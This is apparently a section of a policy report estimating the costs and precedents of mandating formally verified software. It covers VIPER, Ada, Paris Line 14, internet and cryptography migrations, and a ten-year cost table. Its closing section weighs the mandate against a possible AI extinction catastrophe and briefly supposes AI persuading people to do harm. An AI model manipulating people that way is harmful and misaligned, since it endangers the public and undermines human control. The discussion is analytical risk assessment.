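A dispute over another British project showed how much a claim of proof could hide. In the 1980s the ministry's researchers designed VIPER, a simple processor for safety-critical equipment. They described it at several levels: what each instruction does, the steps the processor takes to carry it out, the main blocks of the chip, and the circuits inside each block.

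Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to prove that the second description matched the first, and completed part of the proof for the third. The designers checked the circuits by other means, including extensive simulation. Publicity for the chip nevertheless promised a proof that it conformed to its specification. Cohn objected in 1989 that a proof can connect one description to another, but not to a piece of silicon. Reviewers working for NASA also concluded that nobody had formally verified the chip, as they used the term.

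Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to market VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 over the claims. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. A modern mandate could avoid some of this argument by naming the proof checkers it accepts. It would also have to name the descriptions that the proof must connect, because any checker would accept a valid proof that covered only VIPER's first step.

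### The US military's Ada requirement

In the 1970s the US military found that its projects used more than 450 programming languages. It sponsored a new one, Ada, whose compilers catch many mistakes that a C compiler lets through. Ada doesn't require proofs, but the effort to impose it is the closest precedent for making a large industry change its software tools.

The Pentagon required the programming language Ada for new mission-critical systems from 1984. In 1991, Congress extended this to all the military's software, where cost-effective. The early compilers were slow and expensive. Project managers could apply for a waiver, but many used another language without one. Commercial programmers had chosen C and C++, so Ada had fewer tools, libraries and people to hire.

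By 1996 the number of languages in major projects had fallen to 37, and Ada was common in weapons but had hardly spread outside defence and aviation. A National Research Council committee recommended keeping the requirement only for certain combat software, where the military had no commercial product to buy. The Pentagon ended the requirement altogether in 1997. Ada survives in aircraft, trains and other systems whose makers chose it on its merits.

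### Where formal proof took hold

Paris has relied on proved software for longer than most Orange Book products were on sale. In 1989 the city's transport operator, RATP, introduced a partly verified system that controls train speeds on the RER A line and lets trains run closer together. RATP then wanted a driverless metro line, now Line 14, and the manufacturer, Matra, used Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method.

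In B, engineers begin with a short description that includes the safety rule, such as "two trains are never in the same section of track". They add detail in stages, for instance how a train reports its position and what happens if a report is late, and prove at each stage that the rule still holds. The last stage is simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada. Line 14's safety-critical software has about 86,000 lines of Ada. Abrial reports that it required 27,800 proofs and that people had to guide about 8% of them, which took roughly seven person-months. The engineers dropped unit testing for this software. The line opened in 1998, and the developers reported that later tests and early service revealed no errors in the proved part.

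In the late 1980s, the regulator would not license the first reactor at the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario until it had better evidence that the software in the plant's two emergency shutdown systems was correct. David Parnas, a computer scientist advising the regulator, proposed a method based on tables. One team wrote tables showing what the output should be under every condition. For a pressure sensor, a table might specify a shutdown above one limit, no shutdown below a lower limit, and no change in between, so that a reading near the limit doesn't switch the alarm on and off. A second team used only the code to make tables of what each part did, and a third team compared the two sets.

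People did all of this by hand, and it delayed an expensive power station. The regulator then granted a licence on condition that the company later rewrote the software to make it easier to check. The programs had only thousands of lines and did a single job.

In civil aviation, manufacturers decide whether a proof is worthwhile. The main software standard, DO-178C, came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. A manufacturer may replace some tests with proofs if its notation is precise, its method never reports a false property as true, and it can justify its assumptions. It must still run tests on the real flight computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the hardware. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, under an earlier version of the standard. Because proofs were optional, regulators never had to force a reluctant company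 to learn formal methods, and companies that learned them could save money on testing.

### Why some requirements lasted

| Software | Size of the critical software | Who wanted the proof | How fast the product changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP and the VAX kernel | about 20,000 lines; almost 50,000 statements (A1 required a proof only of the design) | US agencies, which could buy something else | new hardware every few years |
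| Paris Line 14 | about 86,000 lines | one operator, ordering one system | slowly, over decades |
| Darlington shutdown systems | thousands of lines | a regulator that could keep the reactor closed | rarely |
| Thales smart card | one interpreter | a manufacturer seeking the top rating | new versions every year or so |

Longer software was not necessarily harder to prove. Line 14's software was about four times as long as SCOMP's, yet its proofs went all the way down to a program that a tool could translate, while SCOMP's covered only the design. Line 14 was probably easier to prove because the engineers designed it for proof and knew what it had to do. The rule against two trains in one section doesn't change when a competitor launches a faster train. The Orange Book, by contrast, had to set one specification for every kind of computer, and the computers changed while evaluators and manufacturers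 were still arguing about the specification.

The buyer's power made the largest difference. RATP and the Canadian regulator could wait for proofs, and nobody could sell Paris or Ontario an unproved system in the meantime. The American and British defence ministries were rich but made up a small part of the computer market, and they depended on products that companies developed for other customers. When the rules made those products hard to buy, officials waived or dropped the rules.

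A component mandate would resemble the successful cases, since a cryptographic library has a stable public specification and a limited job. A universal mandate would cover the kind of product that failed under A1. If governments enforced it everywhere, however, it would break the vicious circle in one place, because buyers could no longer choose a cheaper system without a proof. AI could break the circle in another place by reducing the years that a proof adds to development. A faster proof might have let Digital ship the VAX kernel while its hardware was still new, but Digital and the evaluators would still have had to agree on what the Orange Book meant.

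## How long did earlier replacements of infrastructure take, and what did they cost?

Even if every new product came with a proof, billions of machines and programs without one would still be in use. A universal mandate would require replacing them, and people tend to keep equipment that works. Nobody has replaced all of the world's computing infrastructure, but engineers have changed parts that nearly every computer depends on, and a law made American railways install a new safety system on more than 57,000 miles of route. The quickest of these changes took about four years, and the slowest is still unfinished after three decades.

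### IPv6: half finished after 30 years

Every packet of data on the internet carries the numerical address of the computer it is going to. The original system, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, or roughly one for every two people alive today. Engineers published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, in 1995 and revised it in 1998. It uses 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

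A computer with only an IPv6 address can't reach a website with only an IPv4 address without a translator in between, because an IPv4 packet has no room for a 128-bit IPv6 address. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep IPv4 running or provide translators until nearly everyone else has switched. An early adopter pays for both systems and gets little in return, because IPv4 still reaches every important website.

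The shortage of addresses should have forced the change, and the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses did run out in February 2011. By then, however, network operators had a way to share addresses, called network address translation (NAT). Suppose a laptop and a phone in the same home open the same website. The home router has one public address, and it gives each connection a different port number before sending it on:

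    laptop, private address 192.168.1.5  →  203.0.113.7, port 61001
    phone,  private address 192.168.1.6  →  203.0.113.7, port 61002

When a reply arrives for port 61002, the router looks up the port in its table and passes the reply to the phone. There are 65,536 port numbers, so an internet provider that allows each customer 1,000 of them can put about 65 customers behind one address. One drawback is that a website that blocks one abusive customer may also block the other 64. But a provider can introduce address sharing without anyone else having to change anything. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* attributes the slow progress of IPv6 to NAT and to the lack of attractive new features.

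On 28 March 2026, Google recorded for the first time that half of its users were connecting over IPv6. It was a Saturday, when fewer people connect from offices, whose networks have generally been slower to switch. Adoption is uneven across the world, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Tom's Hardware reports that APNIC puts the global figure at 43%. Google's figure had risen by less than four percentage points in a year, and at that rate the other half would take about 13 more years to switch.

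Nobody knows the total cost of switching to IPv6, because companies mostly bought the equipment as part of ordinary upgrades. In 2005, economists at RTI International estimated that the United States would spend about $25 billion on the switch between 1997 and 2025, mainly on staff time. Network operators and their customers have paid for the switch.

Network address translation (NAT) made the move to IPv6 less urgent, and other partial fixes could do the same for a proof requirement. Memory tagging, dividing software into compartments and AI bug-finding all reduce the harm that unproved software can do, and a system's owner can adopt them without waiting for anyone else.

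### HTTPS: fast after 20 slow years

Plain HTTP sends web pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular site, so that the visitor's browser can check it has reached the right one. Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994, but at the end of 2015 only about 40% of pages loaded in Firefox used it. By early 2020 the figure was about 81%.

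One reason for the sudden growth was that certificates became free. Site owners used to pay from about ten to several hundred dollars a year, and had to install and renew the certificates themselves. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, began giving its customers free certificates in 2014 (Cloudflare, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has offered them to everyone since December 2015.

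Let's Encrypt also automated the issuing of certificates. A program on the website's server asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random string of characters. The program puts the string at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds it there, which shows that the program controls the site, it issues the certificate. This takes seconds and needs no staff, so in 2018 Let's Encrypt could serve a large part of the web on a budget of about $3 million, mostly from corporate sponsors.

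The other reason was that browser makers began to warn people about sites without HTTPS. In January 2017 Google's Chrome started to label plain HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all plain HTTP pages. Only a few companies make the browsers that most people use, so they could use these warnings to put pressure on sites worldwide within a few weeks.

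HTTP and HTTPS worked well together, because a server can offer both at the same time and redirect visitors from one to the other. The main difficulty was material from other companies. Browsers block unencrypted scripts on encrypted pages, so a newspaper couldn't switch until its advertising networks had switched. Site owners paid for the change, and most of the expense was their engineers' time.

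Let's Encrypt was able to automate its test because the test checks only who controls a website, not whether the site is fraudulent. A compiler could similarly automate proofs of memory safety, but not proofs that a program does what it should.

### The year 2000 repairs: a date nobody could move

Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 1999, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, it would calculate 00 − 65 = −65.

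Programmers could fix this by storing all four digits, but they had to change every file that contained a date and every program that read those files. Another fix, called windowing, left the files alone and changed how programs read them. For example, a program might treat 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This was cheaper, but such a program will misread dates from 2030 on.

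The year-2000 repairs had several advantages over other replacements. No government could postpone the deadline. Engineers could test a system by setting its clock to the last minute of 1999 and watching what happened. A company benefited from repairing its payroll program whether or not others repaired theirs, although companies that exchanged data had to agree on how to write the dates. Large organisations did most of the repairs in the second half of the 1990s.

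Before 2000, the research firm Gartner forecast that fixing the Year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Afterwards, another firm, IDC, put the total at $308 billion, including $134 billion in the United States. The US Commerce Department's estimate for the country was about $100 billion. The figures differ partly because many companies bought new systems that they would have needed soon anyway. The systems' owners paid for the work, including the US federal government, which spent about $8.5 billion.

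Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries that did far less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the programme reply that those countries had fewer old custom-made systems, and that their suppliers gave them fixes that American and British customers had already paid for. Some failures did hurt people. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

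Nobody left a comparable set of systems unrepaired as a control, so the dispute over whether the repairs were needed can't be settled with much precision. The repairs to banking and payroll systems were probably necessary because their calculations depended on dates, but the case for checking every lift and photocopier was much weaker.

A proof requirement would have no such date. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, cybersecurity adviser Ari Schwartz says that policymakers often pay for security only after something has gone wrong, and cites the year 2000 work as a case where they paid in time.

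### Positive train control: 12 years by law

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. A computer on the locomotive receives the signals and speed limits by radio, calculates the train's stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the driver does not brake in time.

In 1970, American safety investigators asked for a study of automatic train control, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and gave the railroads until the end of 2015 to install it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* says the law covered main lines with regular passenger trains and main lines where the largest freight railroads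 carried chemicals that are poisonous to inhale.

In 2015 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that 20 of the 29 railroads it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. Several railroads announced that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals in January 2016 rather than break the law. Enforcing the deadline would have stranded commuters, so about two months beforehand Congress extended it to the end of 2018, or the end of 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) told the Senate that the system was running on 87% of the required route miles by June 2019. The system covered all 57,536 miles by 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline.

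The delay had several causes. The railroads couldn't buy a finished system in 2008, so a few suppliers had to design one while the deadline approached. The railroads also needed radio frequencies and thousands of new antennas, and antenna construction stopped for about a year while regulators decided how to protect historic and tribal sites. Railroads run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's equipment. Nearly 100 railroads had to coordinate, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020).

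Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) gives the government's cost estimate as about $14 billion, or roughly $240,000 per mile of route. About $2 billion in federal loans and grants went mostly to commuter lines, and the freight companies largely paid for their own equipment. The freight companies had little reason to install PTC voluntarily, because the regulator itself estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about 20 times as much as the accidents it would prevent. The delay also led to eight deaths in May 2015, when a speeding train derailed in Philadelphia. Investigators concluded that PTC would have prevented the accident.

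Congress had authority over every railroad involved, and a railroad can't move its tracks abroad. Software regulators would have to deal with far more companies, and those companies could move more easily.

### Post-quantum cryptography: a deadline that is moving closer

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and anyone check a digital signature. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have built one, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when one exists. Anything that must stay secret for decades therefore needs protection in advance.

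The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacement algorithms in December 2016, received 82 candidates, and published its first three standards in August 2024. The White House budget office's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2024) estimates that moving the government's priority systems to new algorithms will cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. A significant part of the money is for replacing equipment that can't run new algorithms because the old ones are built into the hardware or because it lacks the capacity. The year 2000 repairs cost the federal government about $16 billion in 2024 dollars, but that total included the military.

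In June 2026 the White House set firmer dates. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) requires the most important civilian systems to use the new methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. It also requires officials to propose a rule that would bind government contractors by the end of 2030. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gives the remaining systems until 2035 and tells agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring those that can't be upgraded.

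On the web, key agreement has been fairly easy to change. A browser offers the server both an old method and a new one. A server that supports only the old method ignores the new one, and the connection still works. If the server supports both, the two computers combine the results, and an attacker has to break both methods to read anything. Browser makers and large networks could therefore switch on the new method without anyone's permission. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare now use post-quantum encryption, up from just over 65% in April. But only 18% of origin servers, the machines that host the websites, support it.

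Signatures are harder to replace. If a government signs its digital passports with a new algorithm, a border gate that supports only the old one can't check them. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that an early adopter of the new signatures gains little until others can verify them. Secure boot also depends on signatures, and the NSA warns in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* that the part of the computer that checks them may be impossible to update after purchase. If attackers learned to forge the old signatures, a computer that couldn't be updated would accept their firmware for as long as it stayed in use. Chips that check proofs would have the same weakness if they relied on a fixed signature method to protect the checker.

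Testing may cause further delays. Government buyers need cryptographic products that an accredited laboratory has tested and NIST has certified. According to OMB, by 2024 the queue was already longer than the testing and certification programme could handle.

### How the findings of late 2026 changed the timetable

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards. It is not a practical threat. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, says the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The group recommends continuing the migration and designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly.

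Separately, US officials said on 2 December that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of the old cryptographic systems still in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new standards.

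They have not said which methods are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes one expert's inference that the findings include an attack on widely used elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If that is right, the old timetable was based on the wrong danger, because attackers would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

Organisations that control their own software responded within days. Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for completing its migration from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) urged everyone to "aggressively accelerate" and plans to publish earlier dates for retiring the old methods. Britain had kept its milestones of 2028, 2031 and 2035 after the 30 November papers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

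The rest of the world will probably take much longer. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* cites a NIST warning that new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years to reach the whole technology sector. Soghoian worries that the world will repeat the year 2000 upgrade without the years of planning and testing, and that hurried changes will take important systems down.

Proofs about code would not have prevented this problem, because a library can follow its standard exactly even if the mathematics behind the standard is weak. Infrastructure built from proved programs would therefore still need to change its algorithms from time to time.

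### What went with speed

The table sets the five replacements beside a universal mandate.

| Replacement | Deadline | Do old and new work together? | Clear test of completion | Benefit of moving first | Gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | none | only with translators, or by running both | yes: a network can turn IPv4 off | very little | none with power over the thousands of networks |
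| HTTPS | none, but warnings from 2017 | yes | yes: the browser checks | no warning, and safer customers | a few browser makers |
| Year 2000 repairs | fixed by the calendar | mostly, except for shared data | mostly: set the clock forward | the company's own systems keep working | none |
| Positive train control | set by law, then extended | partly: trains cross between railroads | yes: a regulator certifies each system | small compared with the cost | one regulator, and Congress |
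| Post-quantum cryptography | 2030 to 2035 for US agencies, likely to move forward | yes for key agreement, less so for signatures | partly: owners must find every use of the old methods | good for secrets, small for signatures | standards bodies, browser makers, certificate issuers |
| Universal proof mandate | none | proved programs run on old machines, but new machines reject old programs | yes for each proof, but only against its specification | fewer break-ins, but an enforcing computer loses most existing software | chip makers, operating-system makers, many governments |

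The move to HTTPS and the year 2000 repairs were the quickest, and in both cases an organisation that acted alone benefited at once. An early adopter of IPv6 had to wait for everyone else to adopt it too. The railroads took 12 years despite a legal deadline and a clear test, because the equipment didn't exist yet and each railroad depended on the others. A deadline seems to help most when the tools are ready and nobody can extend it.

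When a few companies control a technology, change can also be quick if they want it, as with the switch to HTTPS. Chips and operating systems also come from a few companies, but a company that sold computers unable to run its customers' programs would lose those customers, whereas browser makers lost almost nothing by adding a warning label.

Five chosen cases can't establish a general rule. They differ in size, purpose and period, and several of their features occur together, so nobody can tell how much each one matters. All five are also well-known changes that are finished or still under way. A fairer sample would include abandoned changes, such as the move to the OSI network protocols. The US government required its agencies to buy products that supported OSI from 1990, but the agencies mostly kept using the internet's protocols, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

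HTTPS and post-quantum encryption spread quickly because computers went on accepting the old methods, but this leaves connections open to a downgrade attack, in which somebody interferes with a connection so that both sides fall back on the old method. Cloudflare says that systems are therefore not secure until they switch the old methods off. A gradual move to proved software would have the same gap. Computers could begin by labelling unproved programs, as Chrome labelled unencrypted pages, and most owners would hardly notice the change. But until those computers refused to run unproved programs, an attacker could leave out the proof.

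## What would the whole replacement cost?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of replacing the world's computers and software with formally verified ones. Published figures cover only parts of the job, and their costs per line of code differ by a factor of a thousand.

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of old code, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages a DARPA programme that is trying to automate the translation of C into Rust. IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending $100 million to move 100 million lines to Rust by 2030, or $1 a line, using AI for much of the work. Neither figure includes the cost of proving that the new code does what it should.

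The amount of code is also uncertain. According to SoftwareSeni's *Microsoft's billion line Rust rewrite*, a Microsoft engineer estimates that 20 to 40 billion lines of C and C++ need rewriting across the industry. Guesses for code in all languages range from hundreds of billions of lines to trillions. At seL4's old price of $350 a line, 500 billion lines would cost $175 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

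For a much smaller job, *Patching all security relevant open source software* gives a rough estimate of $1.9 billion to fix every exploitable flaw in the open-source software behind the internet. The range is $31 million to $168 billion.

### A rough estimate for each mandate

The estimate below covers ten years at 2026 prices. Most inputs are assumptions, chosen as round numbers so that readers can substitute their own.

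The software price is $100 a line. If AI saved as much on seL4 as it did on the Move project, seL4's price would fall to between $70 and $90 a line, and the remaining $10 to $30 allows for rewriting the program. A component mandate covers 10 million lines, about 600 times the size of Microsoft's SymCrypt work. A critical-infrastructure mandate covers 2 billion lines, and a universal mandate covers 100 billion.

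The estimate adds another 50% of the software cost to cover certification, running both the old and new systems, and keeping the proofs up to date. GrammaTech, which sells software-analysis tools, points out that a full rewrite needs a completely new safety case and that the owner has to maintain the old system in the meantime.

The added cost of hardware can be estimated from chip sales. Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports an industry forecast of $1,803 billion in sales for 2026, including $1,023 billion for memory and $464 billion for logic chips. If every new chip had CHERI's protection, and this made logic chips 5% more expensive, it would add $23 billion a year. CHERI also needs one tag bit for every 128 bits of memory, which would add $8 billion a year. The total of about $30 billion a year excludes tamper-detecting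 enclosures, which nobody has yet built and priced.

Slower programs need more chips to do the same work. A 5% loss of speed would cost about $90 billion a year. That estimate may be too low, because *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) warns that prototype hardware defences against the use of freed memory still carry a "heavy tax".

The cost of losing features depends on what people would pay for them. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts IT spending of $7.35 trillion in 2027, up 15%, which implies about $6.4 trillion in 2026. If programmers had to drop features worth 1% of the 2026 figure, the loss would be $64 billion a year.

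The estimate assumes that the affected organisations lose one day's output to downtime during the whole changeover. Critical infrastructure accounts for a fifth of economic output. It also accounts for a quarter of chip sales and IT spending, mainly because AI data centres buy so much.

| Cost over ten years, in billions of dollars | Component mandate | Critical-infrastructure mandate | Universal mandate |
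|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, specifications and proofs | 1 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Certification, proof upkeep and running two systems | 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 |
| More expensive chips | 0 | 75 | 300 |
| Lost speed | 0 | 225 | 900 |
| Downtime | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| Features forgone | 0 | 160 | 640 |
| Early scrapping, with ten years' notice | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 1.5 | about 1,100 | about 17,600 |

The whole replacement would cost about $1.8 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the world now spends on information technology. That figure falls between the $1 trillion and $50 trillion that Tegmark and Omohundro ask their readers to consider.

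### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

The cost of scrapping existing hardware depends mostly on how much notice owners get. If phones, laptops and servers last five years and lose value evenly, owners hold five years' worth of purchases, with half their value left on average. If owners also spend $2.1 trillion a year on these devices, or a third of all IT spending, a law that banned them all overnight would waste about $5.3 trillion.

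Industrial controllers and large medical devices last much longer. If they last 20 years, and buyers spend $200 billion a year on machines whose computers can't be replaced separately, an overnight ban would waste another $2 trillion. These lifetimes are assumptions too. Many phones probably last less than five years and some medical devices closer to ten years, while some equipment in power stations and on railways lasts longer than 20.

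| Years between compliant equipment going on sale and the ban | Waste: phones, laptops and servers | Waste: controllers and medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.3 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2 | $1.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 5 | none | $1.1 trillion |
| 10 | none | $0.5 trillion |
| 20 | none | none |

Five years' notice would therefore avoid about 85% of the waste. The rest would be in factories, hospitals and power grids, where a critical-infrastructure mandate would apply first. Many of the machines there might be exempt from a universal mandate, because a simple controller may not count as "sufficiently powerful" hardware.

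The notice period can't start until people can buy compliant machines, and nobody sells them yet.

A short deadline might be impossible to meet at any price. To replace five years' worth of servers in one year, factories would have to make five times as many as usual. Chip makers are already struggling to meet demand from AI companies, and Libnanews attributes part of this year's jump in memory sales to higher prices. The chip figures in the estimate are therefore probably too high for a normal year, and they are changing quickly. In June, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecast chip sales of $1.51 trillion for this year, nearly $300 billion less than the December figure.

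Waiting for normal turnover saves most of the hardware cost but much less of the software cost, because a company that replaces its servers usually moves its old programs to the new ones. Bernardi and colleagues cite a life expectancy of 25 years for a large software system.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new total for a universal mandate.

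| Assumption | Low case | Total | High case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per line ($100) | $10 | $4 trillion | $1,000 | $153 trillion |
| Lines of code (100 billion) | 30 billion | $7 trillion | 500 billion | $78 trillion |
| Features forgone (1% of IT spending) | none | $17 trillion | 20% | $30 trillion |
| Lost speed (5%) | 1% | $17 trillion | 30% | $22 trillion |
| Notice (10 years) | 20 years | $17 trillion | 2 years | $21 trillion |

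The total cost depends far more on the price per line and the number of lines than on anything else. It is about $3 trillion if both are at their low values and more than $750 trillion if both are at their high values. Nobody could pay the higher figure, which is seven years of the world's output.

The price of verified code is likely to fall. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux networking code that aims to show AI can cut such work from person-years to person-days. A reduction from one person-year to one person-day would bring seL4's price below $2 a line. This is still an aim, and it might not apply to messier software. But even at $10 a line, nearly two-thirds of the universal total would come from chips, lost speed, downtime, features and scrapping, and better AI provers would do little to reduce those costs.

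The 1% for lost features also depends on people being able to keep using neural networks, which a strict mandate might rule out. Gartner expects IT spending to rise by nearly $1 trillion in 2027, largely because of AI. If the mandate blocked only that increase, and spending otherwise stayed flat, the loss over ten years would be almost $10 trillion, not counting any benefit to users beyond what they pay.

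### What faulty software costs now

The most widely quoted figure comes from CISQ, an industry body that develops software quality standards. *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022) estimates that poor software cost the United States at least $2.41 trillion that year, or about 10% of the country's output. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2002 government estimate of only $60 billion, or 0.6% of output. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two studies count, though software also does much more now than it did then.

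There are several reasons to distrust the larger figure. Synopsys' *Software Quality Issues in the U.S. Cost an Estimated $2.41 Trillion* (2022) discloses that Synopsys, which then sold tools for finding software flaws, co-sponsored the study. CISQ's list of the worst recent failures includes a bug-ridden video game and a fault that made TikTok users' followers disappear overnight. CISQ blames software weaknesses for every failure on the list. Yet it traces the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which cut off nearly half the fuel supply of the US East Coast, to a stolen password, and it describes the facts of two other cases as unclear.

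The total also includes costs that proofs might not remove. BetaNews' *Poor quality software costs businesses over $2 trillion* reports that problems with old systems made up $520 billion of the 2020 estimate of $2.08 trillion. Much of the $520 billion is spent keeping outdated programs running. The remaining $1.56 trillion is the same figure Bernardi and colleagues give for software failures in 2022, so they probably took it from the earlier edition.

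CISQ separately estimates $1.52 trillion of "technical debt", the cost of fixing shortcuts that programmers took. This backlog has built up over many years, so it shouldn't be counted in a yearly loss.

The number of known flaws has since risen sharply. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that a forecasting group raised its projection for 2026 to about 66,000 recorded vulnerabilities after the count ran 46% above its February forecast. But by mid-November the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

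Some of these dangers are old. AI is finding existing flaws, and CIS says the security firm VulnCheck has been working through a backlog of flaws that had never received an official number. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic, but if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too.

### How much of the loss could proofs prevent?

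Wallach says that roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome involve memory-safety errors, which proofs can rule out. Proofs can also prevent some failures in memory-safe programs. In November 2025, a Rust program at Cloudflare stopped because a value it expected was missing, causing an outage. Trying to prove that the program never stops this way would have exposed the mistake.

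However, 70% of flaws don't necessarily cause 70% of losses. SoS-VO's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* describes the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which disrupted medical claims processing across the United States and cost the company's owner more than $2.8 billion. The attackers got in through a remote-access page that didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so they could have got in even if the page had no bugs.

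Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to write a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. The Colonial Pipeline attackers had valid credentials, so the company's system could have met that specification throughout the attack. A stricter specification could require a second proof of identity, but somebody would have to think of it, and staff can be tricked into giving away the second proof too. A formally verified banking program would still send money to a fraudster if the customer requested the transfer.

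Nobody seems to have measured what share of losses proofs could prevent, but suppose it is a quarter. The low estimate of total losses applies the 2002 figure, 0.6% of output, to the whole world. The high estimate uses 7.7% of output, which is CISQ's 2022 figure minus a quarter for problems with old systems, in line with the 2020 edition. Proofs would then save between $160 billion and $2 trillion a year.

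Over ten years, a universal mandate would save $1.6 trillion to $20 trillion and cost about $18 trillion. It would roughly pay for itself at the high end of that range and lose most of the money at the low end. If a quarter of the losses occur in critical infrastructure, a mandate there would save $0.4 trillion to $5 trillion and cost $1.1 trillion, which gives it better odds, though it could still lose money. A component mandate could pay for itself by preventing a single failure as expensive as the Change Healthcare attack.

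These comparisons overstate the mandates' benefits by counting ten full years of them, even though the replacement itself would take years. But they also leave out the benefits after the tenth year, when most of the rewriting would be finished. The savings might be smaller if AI tools removed most of the bugs even without the mandates.

### Adding the risk of an AI catastrophe

Tegmark and Omohundro make their proposal mainly to prevent AI from causing human extinction. None of these loss figures include extinction, and including it could change the answer completely.

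Suppose a catastrophe would permanently end the world's output of $105 trillion a year. With a discount rate of 3%, and no economic growth, that future output is worth $105 trillion ÷ 0.03, or $3,500 trillion today. A universal mandate that cost $17.6 trillion would then be worth its price if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by

    17.6 ÷ 3,500 = 0.5 percentage points

even if it prevented no ordinary losses at all. With a discount rate of 1%, a reduction of less than 0.2 points would be enough. Someone who also counts the value of people's lives, and not just what they produce, would accept a smaller reduction still.

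People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe could reach opposite conclusions about whether the mandate is worth its cost, even if they agree on every other number in this section. If someone puts the chance at 10% and thinks the mandate would remove a tenth of it, that reduction is worth $35 trillion at the 3% rate, about twice the cost. If someone else puts the chance at 0.1%, removing it entirely would be worth $3.5 trillion, a fifth of the cost.

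We can't reliably settle which of them is right. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, and informed people disagree widely about the arguments. The mandate's effect on the risk is just as uncertain. It would prevent little if the danger came from people whom AI had persuaded to do harm, or from a country that ignored the mandate. It could increase the risk if careful developers complied and fell behind careless ones.

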